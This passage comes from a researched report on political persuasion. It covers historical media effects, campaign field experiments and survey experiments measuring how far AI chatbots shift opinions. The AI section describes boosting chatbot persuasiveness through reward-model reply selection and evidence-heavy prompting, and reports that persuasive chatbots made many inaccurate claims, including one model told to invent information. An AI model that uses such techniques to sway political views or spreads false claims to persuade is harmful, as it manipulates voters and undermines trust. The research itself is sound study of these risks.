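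A laboratory experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues supports the main finding. They randomly assigned 80 Croatian students to hear Croatian radio alone, Croatian radio mixed with nationalist Serbian public radio, or Croatian radio mixed with a more neutral Serbian station. Both mixes increased hostility to Serbs, and the one with nationalist radio increased it more. Merely reminding the students of a former enemy seems to have had some effect, and hostile content added to it.

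### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Depression-era America, had about 30 million weekly radio listeners. By 1936 he was using his programme to attack President Franklin Roosevelt. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, compared otherwise similar counties where the signal from his stations differed in strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength lowered Roosevelt's vote share by 2.4 percentage points. Comparisons between neighbouring counties gave similar results.

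The same increase in signal raised regular listening by about 12.1 percentage points. Dividing 2.4 by 12.1 suggests that about 20 of every 100 added listeners turned against Roosevelt. Since an estimated 70.7 percent would have voted for him without the broadcasts, the persuasion rate is 0.198/0.707, or about 28 percent. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang calls this rate very high, because most studies of news media find rates between 6 and 20 percent.

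The rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 11 to 46 percent. The listening figures come from a 1938 poll that asked people to recall whether they had listened regularly before the 1936 election. If many others heard Coughlin occasionally and also changed their votes, the audience was larger than the poll figures and the rate was lower.

The estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7 percent of the vote without Coughlin is hard to believe. He won 58.4 percent in these counties, so Coughlin would have to have reduced his vote by 12 points. The estimate comes from extending a straight line to the weakest signal in the data, about five standard deviations below a typical county. Over the same range, regular listening would have to rise by around 60 percentage points. The persuasion rate does not depend much on this estimate. If Roosevelt's vote without Coughlin had been 60 percent,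 the rate would be 33 percent.

Roosevelt still won the 1936 election by a landslide. William Lemke, the candidate Coughlin backed, got about 2 percent of the national vote. Coughlin evidently turned more listeners against Roosevelt than he won over to Lemke.

Father Charles Coughlin's radio broadcasts may later have helped the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Cities with more exposure to them were more likely to have a Bund chapter. This relation appeared only after he became openly antisemitic in the late 1930s, which makes a permanent difference between the cities a less likely explanation. Some effects on opinion persisted after he left the air. Counties with higher literacy were less affected by the broadcasts.

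### Cable news in the United States

Fox News started in October 1996 and was on cable in 20 percent of US towns by November 2000. In *The Fox News effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) argue that, after adjusting for local characteristics, which towns got the channel early was largely a matter of chance. Across the 9,256 towns they compared, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel was available.

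An effect of that size could decide a close election like the 2000 presidential election, which came down to 537 votes in Florida. DellaVigna and Kaplan put the channel's persuasion rate at anywhere from 3 to 28 percent, depending on who counts as a viewer. An earlier draft of their paper gave 3 to 8 percent. Suppose, for example, that a channel adds half a point to a party's vote in a town where half the residents already support it. If 20 percent of residents count as viewers, the rate is 5 percent. If only the 4 percent who watch regularly count, it is 25 percent.

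Cable firms may also have added Fox News first in towns that were already turning Republican. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, therefore relied instead on local differences in Fox News's channel number, which affects how often people come across it. Local satellite customers, who had a different channel list, did not watch more Fox News in places where cable firms gave it a better position. This suggests that the firms had not given it better positions where viewers were conservative.

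Watching an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the channel's position in the cable lineup. A 2014 draft of the study reported 0.9 points for four extra minutes, nearly twice as much per minute. Such revisions are normal, but they show that even with a careful design, the estimates depend a good deal on the choice of model.

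Longer viewing can have a larger effect, but heavy viewers mostly agree with the channel already, so 0.3 points per 2.5 minutes can't simply be scaled up to about seven points for an hour a week. Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which voters choose what to watch and their views then change gradually. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that removing a whole channel from the model could swing vote shares by as much as 6 to 7 percent in later years. He also called the growth of polarisation among the public fairly modest, and much smaller than in Congress.

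### Phones and the internet

Radio and television let a few owners send the same message to many people. Phones and social networks also let those people talk to one another, and their effects on protest look rather different.

The economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied how VK, Russia's largest social network, affected the protests over alleged fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary elections. VK's founder first promoted it among his fellow students in St Petersburg, and it caught on earlier in the cities they came from. The economists compared those cities with others whose students had attended the same university a few years earlier or later, and estimated that 10 percent more VK users led to 19 percent more protesters.

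VK also increased support for the government, so it seems to have brought people onto the streets by helping those who were already angry to organise, much as in Granovetter's threshold model. Protests were rarer in cities where users were split between VK and Facebook, which supports this explanation. The design relies on students having been the only relevant link between their home cities and the founder's university cohort, and the effect appeared only in large cities.

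Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei used lightning, which damages phone masts and slows the spread of coverage, to estimate how mobile phones affected protest in Africa. They found that between 1998 and 2012 phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more grievances and less to lose by missing work. The storms that bring lightning can also ruin harvests, so the method depends on separating the effect of phones from that of the weather.

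Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied how confidence in government changed across 116 countries as 3G, the first widely used fast mobile internet, spread between 2008 and 2017. Approval of governments fell as coverage grew, but only where the internet was uncensored. The fall was larger where the state censored newspapers and television. Phone companies tend to build first in prosperous areas, which could distort the comparison, but prosperity would more likely raise approval than lower it.

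Part of this effect came from people being better informed. News of corruption raised people's perception of corruption more in areas with 3G. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them. Confidence declined over ten years, so governments lost authority slowly, and most of those affected stayed in power or lost office at an ordinary election.

Research on mobile phones and violence has had mixed results. Danning lists three studies that linked better mobile coverage to more violent collective action in Africa, one that linked it to fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq, and one that linked it to less violence in Myanmar. People can use phones to gather a crowd, but also to report a bomb-maker to the police. One of the African studies also found less collective violence where more people owned radios, which fits Edmond's distinction between media the government controls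 and media it doesn't.

### One-sided and contested media

The persuasion rates do not show very clearly that audiences are easier to persuade when they hear only one side, though this seems natural to expect. Adena and colleagues compare their own rates with those from other studies, including one of an independent Russian television channel that campaigned against the governing party in 1999. The figures below also include Coughlin and Serbian radio.

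| Broadcasts | Effect measured | Opponents' access to the medium | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German radio, 1930 | Votes against extremist parties | Nazis and Communists barred | 37% |
| German radio, 1933 | Votes for the Nazis | Nazis in control | 10% |
| Coughlin, 1936 | Votes against Roosevelt | Open, with Roosevelt himself on the air | 28% |
| Russian independent television, 1999 | Votes against the governing party | Open, with state channels on the air | 65% |
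| Fox News, 2000 | Votes for Republicans | Open, with rival channels | 3–28% |
| Serbian radio, 2007 | Votes for extreme Croatian nationalists | Open, with Croatian stations | 3–4% |

The three highest figures all come from messages against somebody. That may reflect psychology, since a voter who turns against a party can choose any other or stay at home. But part of the difference comes from how the rate is calculated. Suppose everyone hears a broadcast, and a party with 20 percent of the vote then gains or loses two percentage points. If it loses them, the broadcast has persuaded two of the party's 20 supporters in every hundred voters, a rate of 10 percent. If it gains them, the broadcast has persuaded two of the other 80, a rate of 2.5 percent, or a quarter as high.

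Persuasion has a larger total effect when one side controls the medium. Fox News had liberal rivals, and in Skaperdas and Vaidya's contest model the efforts of two such sides largely cancel out. A government that owns every transmitter has no rival broadcasters to offset its efforts. The 3G results also suggest that control matters, because the internet hurt a government's standing most where it ended official control of the news.

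State power also gave some broadcasts a credibility that rivals could not match. RTLM told Hutu listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and this was true. German listeners in the late 1930s could likewise be confident that denouncing a Jewish neighbour was safe. Violence followed the broadcasts in both cases, but the promise of impunity came from the people who controlled the police, and a private demagogue or a chatbot could not credibly make it.

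Prior hostility or hardship increased the effect in several of these cases. Nazi radio's effect on deportations and letters was twice as large in places where land ownership had been one standard deviation more unequal than average. African phone users protested in years of hardship. Danning describes a study of broadband in the United States in which internet access raised racial hate crime only in areas that were already more racist. Rwandan radio seems to have had the most effect in villages with little schooling and few Tutsis.

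Repetition may also matter, but the evidence is less consistent. Coughlin had years to build trust, and the cable news model relies on views changing gradually. But a change in who controlled German radio had a measurable effect in five weeks.

### Publication bias and the choice of cases

Journals prefer clear results, which can exaggerate published effects. Suppose a broadcast shifts the vote by one percentage point, and many teams study it with a standard error of one point. About 17 percent of them will find a positive effect that is statistically significant at the usual level. If journals print only those results, the average published effect will be about 2.5 points. With a standard error of a quarter of a point, nearly every team would find a significant effect, and the published average would be close to the true one.

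Small studies with striking results therefore deserve the most skepticism. The study of 16 Croatian villages is an obvious example, even though the laboratory experiment independently supports its finding. The Fox News estimate, which draws on more than 9,000 towns, is less exposed to the problem and is also much smaller in percentage points.

Even if journals printed everything, the choice of cases would also bias the evidence. Economists have studied Goebbels's radio, RTLM, Coughlin and Fox News because people already believed that these broadcasters had changed history, but most stations of the past century probably changed very little. Danning does cite a study that found no relation between access to West German television and protest in East Germany, although many people would have expected one.

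### The effect of a medium and the effect of a message

Most of these studies estimate the effect of a place getting a station, a channel or a network, which is a much larger change than the one extra leaflet or advert that many campaign trials test. A station delivers hundreds of messages over months or years, influences which subjects people talk about, and takes time away from other sources. In the Croatian villages, for example, people who could get Serbian radio listened to Croatian radio less often.

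Listeners also pass on what they hear. If Yanagizawa-Drott had counted only the effect of reception within the same village, he would have found 6,000 extra militia members and missed the other 16,000. A survey experiment that isolates each participant would also miss such spillovers. Ignoring them can also make an effect look smaller than it is, because the "unexposed" villages used for comparison were partly affected too.

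Natural experiments that compare towns miss changes that affect the whole country at once. If television leads every party to choose a more theatrical leader, towns with good and bad reception get the same leaders, so comparing the towns does not reveal this effect. Local results can also overstate the national effect. When one town gets a partisan channel, the channel's opponents may not notice, but when the whole country gets it, they may start their own. Multiplying the local effect by the size of the population ignores that response.

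## Randomised trials of political campaigns

Campaign trials usually measure the effect of one more message on people who have already heard many. American campaigns have let researchers withhold leaflets, visits and adverts from randomly chosen voters during real elections. In most of these trials, the effect on votes is too small to detect.

### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, covering mail, phone calls, home visits, television and online adverts. Their best estimate was that contact in the last two months before a general election, where the parties' nominees face each other, persuaded about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence allowed was one in 175.

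For their own trials, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. It recruited voters by mail for online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that they would not connect the questions with the canvassing. Canvassers then went to these voters' homes and gave them either a political message or a placebo. Kalla and Broockman compared only voters who had come to the door, so they knew that those in the treatment group had talked to a canvasser. The political message was already somewhat personal, because canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then went through the candidates' records on it.

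In the last two months of the 2016 election, campaign conversations with voters reduced support for the campaign's side by an estimated quarter of a percentage point, with a standard error of one point. When earlier trials of visits and phone calls are included, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.5 to 1.7 points, so a visit may still increase support slightly.

The canvassers were competent. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, and it raised turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina in 2016.

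Two campaigns cancelling each other out also cannot explain the zero, because an opposing campaign does not know who is in the treatment group and so cannot send its replies only to them. But an election crowded with messages could still produce a result close to zero. In the contest model, with b at 0.5 points, one side's 101st message adds only 0.005 points.

Kalla and Broockman doubt that this kind of message saturation explains their result, because few voters in these races had received any other persuasive visit, and voters in hard-fought primaries and ballot measures (direct votes on a law) remained persuadable. This is good evidence against the idea that people were tired of canvassers, but weaker evidence against the idea that they had already heard the arguments on television. Kalla and Broockman themselves argue something similar to the second idea, that by the autumn voters have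 taken in all the information they care to keep, and party loyalty mostly determines the rest of their choice.

Three campaigns did have detectable effects close to a general election. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters, then wrote to those who agreed with it, saying that their Republican senator did not consistently share their view. His opponent gained about four points among them. In North Carolina, leaflets attacking the governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms won over black voters but put off white ones, so Working America dropped many white voters from its list. In Ohio, Working America concentrated on voters whom its earlier experiments had marked as persuadable, and support for Hillary Clinton rose by 2.75 points (range 0.3 to 5.2). Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes. If they are real, they depended on expensive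 research into whom to approach, and two also depended on an opponent's unusually unpopular position.

### Decay over days and weeks

Campaigns can persuade people early in an election year, but the effect seems to wear off. Kalla and Broockman found four campaigns in which researchers had varied the timing of the contact or the survey. The figures are percentage-point changes in support.

| Campaign | Early contact, immediate survey | Early contact, survey near the election | Contact near the election |
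|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

All four immediate effects are statistically significant, but none of the later ones are. The television adverts for Governor Rick Perry give the strongest evidence of decay, and their effect was gone within a week.

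Some of the apparent decay may have arisen because chance inflated the initial estimates. The August canvass in Ohio that raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate had no effect on the presidential race, and a canvass there in early June had no effect on support for the Senate candidate. The largest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be smaller when measured again, even if the persuasion lasts. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Perry result because the initial effect was more than three times its standard error.

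If the effects of advertising fade as fast as they did in Texas, a campaign that advertises for months will be little better off on election day than one that advertises only in the final week. Starting late does not help much either, because the same messages had little effect in the final weeks.

### How much adverts differ

A low average could conceal a few adverts that worked very well among many that didn't work. To test for this, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 survey experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020). Each week they showed new participants one or two current campaign adverts, or a car insurance advert. They tested 49 political adverts.

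On average, an advert moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack adverts did about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. Coppock and colleagues also point out that if journals had printed only the significant results, readers would have seen one impressive success and three adverts that backfired, and would probably have come up with theories to explain the difference.

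A much larger collection of tests shows somewhat more variation. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every test that US campaigns ran on the Swayable platform in 2018 and 2020, with 617 adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. All the clients were Democratic or left-leaning. The archive is complete, so publication bias cannot have inflated its averages. The average advert moved voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 non-presidential races, 1.2 points in the 2020 non-presidential races and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The true effects of individual adverts varied around these averages with standard deviations of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively.

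These figures give a rough idea of how much more persuasive a more skilful message could be. If the presidential adverts' effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten would have an effect of about 1.3 points on average, and the best of 1,000 about 1.8. In the 2018 races, the best of ten would have an effect of 4.6 points, and the best of 1,000 about 7.2. Presidential advertising therefore seems close to the point where more skill adds little, while better adverts could have gained more in the less prominent races. These estimates apply only to the kind of fixed advert that professionals already make, because none of the 617 adverts could answer a viewer's objections.

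Campaigns need to test adverts to find the best one. Hewitt and colleagues found that negative tone, new facts, appeals to anger and many other features did little to predict an advert's success. Features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. In the researchers' simulations, a campaign did best by spending more than a tenth of its media budget on experiments. Rich campaigns gain most from testing, because they can show the winning advert to more people.

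As in most survey experiments, participants had to pay attention and answered questions immediately afterwards, so the effects in ordinary life are probably smaller.

### Large doses of online advertising

The pollster Mark Mellman compared campaign trials to feeding one group a single potato chip and then checking its health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much heavier exposure. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on online adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states, and withheld them from a random group of voters. People whom Facebook could match to the target list received an average of 754 adverts each, or about three a day.

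Overall turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among voters who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, and this 0.7-point gap was only just statistically significant. Facebook matched only about 60 percent of the target list, so the gap among people who could see the adverts may have been nearer 1.2 points.

The trial provides little evidence about persuasion itself, because the researchers had records of who voted but not of how they voted. If a Trump supporter who would have voted anyway switched to Biden, the data did not show it. Many of the 754 adverts also got very little attention, and only 53 percent of the videos played for even two seconds. Acronym's adverts were a small part of what these voters saw. According to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym accounted for 0.68 percent of Facebook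 spending on federal races from February to election day.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) removed the competing adverts too. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to replace every political advert with a non-political one for randomly chosen users in the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw about 23 political adverts a week.

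Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations, opinions of Trump or belief that the election was free and fair. For that last outcome, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.043 standard deviations. It is the outcome in these trials closest to political instability as defined here, because institutions can lose authority when people lose faith in elections.

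However, most presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters, and 46 percent were meant to raise money, while 26 percent were meant to persuade. The study is therefore better evidence of how campaigns used Facebook in 2020 than of what someone focused on persuasion could achieve there.

A finding of "no detectable effect" is also compatible with the adverts having been well worth buying. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing all the adverts, rather than none, added two net votes for a party per 100 of its supporters on Facebook, with a range from −0.2 to 4.2. At the prices campaigns paid, that is about 14 votes per $1,000, and the top of the range is 30. An earlier estimate for television was six votes per $1,000.

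*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) describes an experiment that removed far more than the adverts: users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. They took part in politics less, mainly online. Those who left Facebook knew less about general news but may also have believed less misinformation. The Facebook group's reported votes for Trump may have fallen slightly, but the effect did not meet the threshold set in advance. Experiments of this kind on several platforms have changed people's knowledge more than their opinions. However, six weeks is a short break from a ten-year habit, and the users' friends stayed online.

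### Advertising volume on television

The best evidence on the volume of television advertising comes from natural experiments, because no candidate will let a researcher switch off all their adverts. US television markets have fixed boundaries, and two similar neighbouring counties can receive very different numbers of adverts because one shares a market with a contested state. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti used these boundaries to study the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012. When one party's lead in advertising grew by one standard deviation, its lead in vote share grew by about half a percentage point. Total advertising had almost no effect on turnout. The figure of six votes per $1,000 comes from their study, which estimated that each vote cost about $170.

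John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw also found that candidates gain votes when they advertise more than their opponents, and that the effect is much larger in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Hewitt and colleagues summarise this work as showing that advertising has a small effect on each person, but that these effects can add up to decide a close race.

Spenkuch and Toniatti think adverts mainly change which party's supporters turn out, and Aggarwal and colleagues saw faint signs of the same pattern in Acronym's campaign. Sides and colleagues instead attribute most of the effect to persuasion. Either way, a party gains by advertising more than its opponent and loses most of that gain if the opponent catches up.

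### Where persuasion worked

In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, with no detectable effect. They then gave the same voters a leaflet that also covered a nonpartisan election to the state Supreme Court, which they barely discussed. Support for the judge they favoured rose by about nine points, with a standard error of four. Some people may have had the leaflet beside them when they answered the survey, but the result makes sense because most voters knew little about the judges and the ballot gave no party labels.

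Evidence from ballot measures supports the same conclusion, with an average effect of about three points in the studies Kalla and Broockman collected. Their evidence on party primaries is weaker than they suggest, because the average effect is 4.5 points but the range is −1.4 to 10.4.

Longer conversations may have more lasting effects, at least on some subjects. In an experiment that Broockman and Kalla published in 2016, canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes with each voter discussing prejudice against transgender people. They asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Three months later, these voters were still less prejudiced than a control group. Campaigners call this method deep canvassing, and its use has been limited because it is slow and needs trained people. The experiment also measured attitudes to a minority, which may be easier to change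 than a voter's choice of president because they may depend less on party loyalty.

A change of news source can also change the views of committed partisans. Aggarwal and colleagues cite an experiment that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. The viewers then gave less conservative answers to questions about public health and a future Democratic administration, even though they already lived in a country full of political argument. But the switch took them away from Fox as well as exposing them to CNN, whereas a campaign advert leaves people's usual news sources in place.

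The most recent successful trial used social media creators whom viewers had come to like. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45. The researchers encouraged randomly chosen groups to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some creators were mostly political and progressive. Others mostly made videos about subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally included a progressive message. A third set avoided politics. The researchers offered many participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about the videos.

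Participants who were given quizzes watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator. By election time, followers of either progressive set held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those following the non-political creators. Followers of the mostly political set were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Part of these gaps came from the non-political group moving to the right, probably because its members spent more time on social media when conservative content was doing well there. Progressive creators who rarely mentioned politics influenced policy views about as much as the mostly political ones, and viewers trusted them more.

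Sixty or so videos from trusted people seem to have done more than Acronym's 754 adverts, although the two studies measured different things. Buying such attention is expensive. If quiz payments of $180 per person changed five votes in every 100, each changed vote would cost $3,600. Creators get the same attention free from people who choose to follow them.

None of this brought people onto the streets. Chmel and colleagues found no effect on turnout, attendance at protests or other political activity offline.

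### Small trial effects and large media effects

A message whose effect is too small to detect can still matter if it is repeated and people forget slowly. Suppose a week of messages moves opinion by e points, and a share r of any effect survives to the next week. After many weeks, the total approaches

e/(1 − r)

If e is 0.05 points and r is 0.9, the total is 0.5 points, ten times the effect of one week. If r is 0.2, the total is only 0.06 points. If effects decayed as fast as they did in Texas, almost nothing would accumulate. A news channel or a familiar presenter may have an advantage because the audience comes back each day, before the last effect has worn off.

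Party loyalty could also reconcile the two sets of results. Voters resist adverts just before an election largely because they have already chosen a side, and years of partisan broadcasting may have helped them choose it. A trial that begins after this has happened involves voters who are hard to persuade and does not measure the earlier persuasion. German listeners in 1930 were hearing political news on the radio almost for the first time, so their response is better evidence of the effect of a new medium than an American's response to another leaflet.

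Randomised trials, like comparisons between towns, miss influences that reach everyone at once, such as a candidate changing position or driving the news agenda. Kalla and Broockman explicitly exclude both examples from their conclusion.

Small effects are also hard to detect in trials. A researcher would need to learn the votes of about 2.5 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a message that persuades one voter in 800. Fewer people would be enough if the researcher had good information about how they had planned to vote. Yet one in 800 of the roughly six million people who voted in Florida in 2000 is 7,500 people, many times George W. Bush's winning margin there.

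A change of president is not in itself political instability. The trials took place in a rich democracy with two settled parties, and they measured average effects on ordinary voters. They did not test whether a message can set off a revolt among people waiting for others to act first, or win over the few officials and militia leaders who mattered so much in the German Reformation and in Rwanda. Kalla and Broockman suggest randomly assigning whole campaign strategies to different districts, which would at least capture the effects of repeated messages and conversations between neighbours.

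## Survey experiments on how far AI moves opinions

Adverts and leaflets cannot answer a voter's objections, and canvassers, who can, are slow and expensive. Conversational AI can argue with anyone for pennies. In survey experiments, a chat of under ten minutes has typically moved opinions by between four and ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. The campaign adverts that Coppock and colleagues tested moved opinions of the candidates they targeted by about 1.2 points on such a scale.

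### Conversations with 76,977 people

The largest of these experiments is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a preprint later published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific. They tested 19 language models on 707 political positions, balanced between left and right and covering subjects such as immigration, housing costs and public sector pay.

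Each participant rated three statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and wrote down the reasons for their view. The treatment group then exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so anything that moved both groups equally, such as answering the same questions twice, cancels out.

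Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of people dropped out after learning which group they were in, slightly more in some conditions than in others. The main results stayed the same when the researchers assumed these people had kept their original opinions.

Some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and one by the larger GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinion by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41 and 52 percent, although their own figures for GPT-4o give 48 percent.

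About two thirds of the effect therefore did not require a conversation. A short text by GPT-4o moved opinion about five times as far as a professional campaign advert did in the survey experiment by Coppock and colleagues, a difference that seems too large to come from better writing alone. The choice of subject probably explains a good part of the gap between AI experiments and advertising experiments, because most people have firm opinions about presidential candidates and much weaker ones about, say, public sector pay.

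The effects also lasted longer than those of the Texas television adverts, which were gone within a week. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained, or roughly three to four points. If people had one such conversation a month and each worked as well as the first, the shift would build up to about 9/(1 − 0.4), or 15 points. Later conversations making the same case would probably have less effect than the first.

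Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes an experiment in which neither tailored messages nor conversations with a chatbot persuaded people more than a single basic argument. That experiment was much smaller than the ones that found conversation helps, and it could easily have missed a three-point advantage. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of that size, or fewer if it adjusts for people's starting opinions.

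### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions separately, so they could compare the gain from each change. All figures are points on the 0–100 scale.

| Change to the AI | Added effect | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.50 | 8.6 |
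| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Developers first train a language model on text, and the computing power this takes is the usual measure of the model's scale. They then shape its behavior with further training, called post-training. The models in the study differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000. To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave a set of openly available models identical post-training. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.3 points, with a range from −1.2 to 1.9, so scale may or may not have helped.

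The two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, though the two are thought to be equal in scale. On the researchers' trend line, a model a hundred times larger would be only 3.2 points more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both probably much larger.

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. The first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first part of the study, but this made no clear difference to its persuasiveness. The second used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This worked well for open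 models but much less well for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

Using a reward model increased the opinion change produced by a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. This is mildly reassuring under the contest model, because a tool that every party can copy gives none of them a lasting lead. But it also means that small extremist groups could use the tool, and that the companies that run the large models couldn't control it.

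Personalisation made surprisingly little difference. The chatbots received participants' initial ratings and reasons and, in some versions, their age, education, party and other details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a range from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than one point. Kokotajlo expected AI to learn which approach works on which kind of person. Learning from tens of thousands of conversations did help, but mostly by finding arguments that worked on people in general.

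This result is weaker evidence against the theory of targeted advertising, in which a challenger tells different groups of voters about different subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each chatbot a position to defend, so it could tailor only its arguments. A real campaign could also choose which subject to raise with each voter.

### Facts, true and false

The researchers gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Telling it to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Storytelling and other approaches from psychology had smaller effects. Deep canvassing, which had lasting effects when human canvassers used it in Miami, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive, perhaps because people don't care much whether a machine listens to them.

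The more checkable claims a chatbot made, the more it tended to persuade. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across the versions tested. Factual claims are a plausible explanation for the chatbots' success, but the experiment does not prove it, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot more direct or keep it on the subject. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions is also uncertain, with a range from 0.09 to 0.99.

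Many of the claims were wrong. A version of GPT-4o with access to web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. For claims made by the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78 percent under other instructions but only 62 percent when it was told to use facts and evidence. The reward model also made open models slightly less accurate.

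The evidence suggests that lying does not make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims and became, if anything, slightly less persuasive. False claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A chatbot trying to produce 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of true ones it can recall and adds others that merely sound right.

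Combining the most effective model, training and instructions raised the average effect to 15.9 points. The effect was 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the position, partly because someone who starts at 20 has much more room to rise than someone who starts at 80. To obtain these figures, the researchers predicted which 500 conversations would be most persuasive and then measured their effects, which guards against selecting conversations whose results were high by chance. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, about 30 percent of which were inaccurate.

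### Conversations about candidates

Hause Lin, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on a harder subject, the choice between candidates in a national election. They ran similar experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Rand was also a senior author of the British study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

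In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the chatbots were told to be positive, respectful and factual and to acknowledge the other person's views. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated* reports that about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate than among those who already supported that candidate.

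A separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced much larger effects, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) put above ten points in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Kalla and Broockman similarly found in trials that campaigning moved voters more on ballot measures and in obscure judicial elections than in contests between well-known candidates. People who have already made up their minds seem to resist AI as they resist any other persuader.

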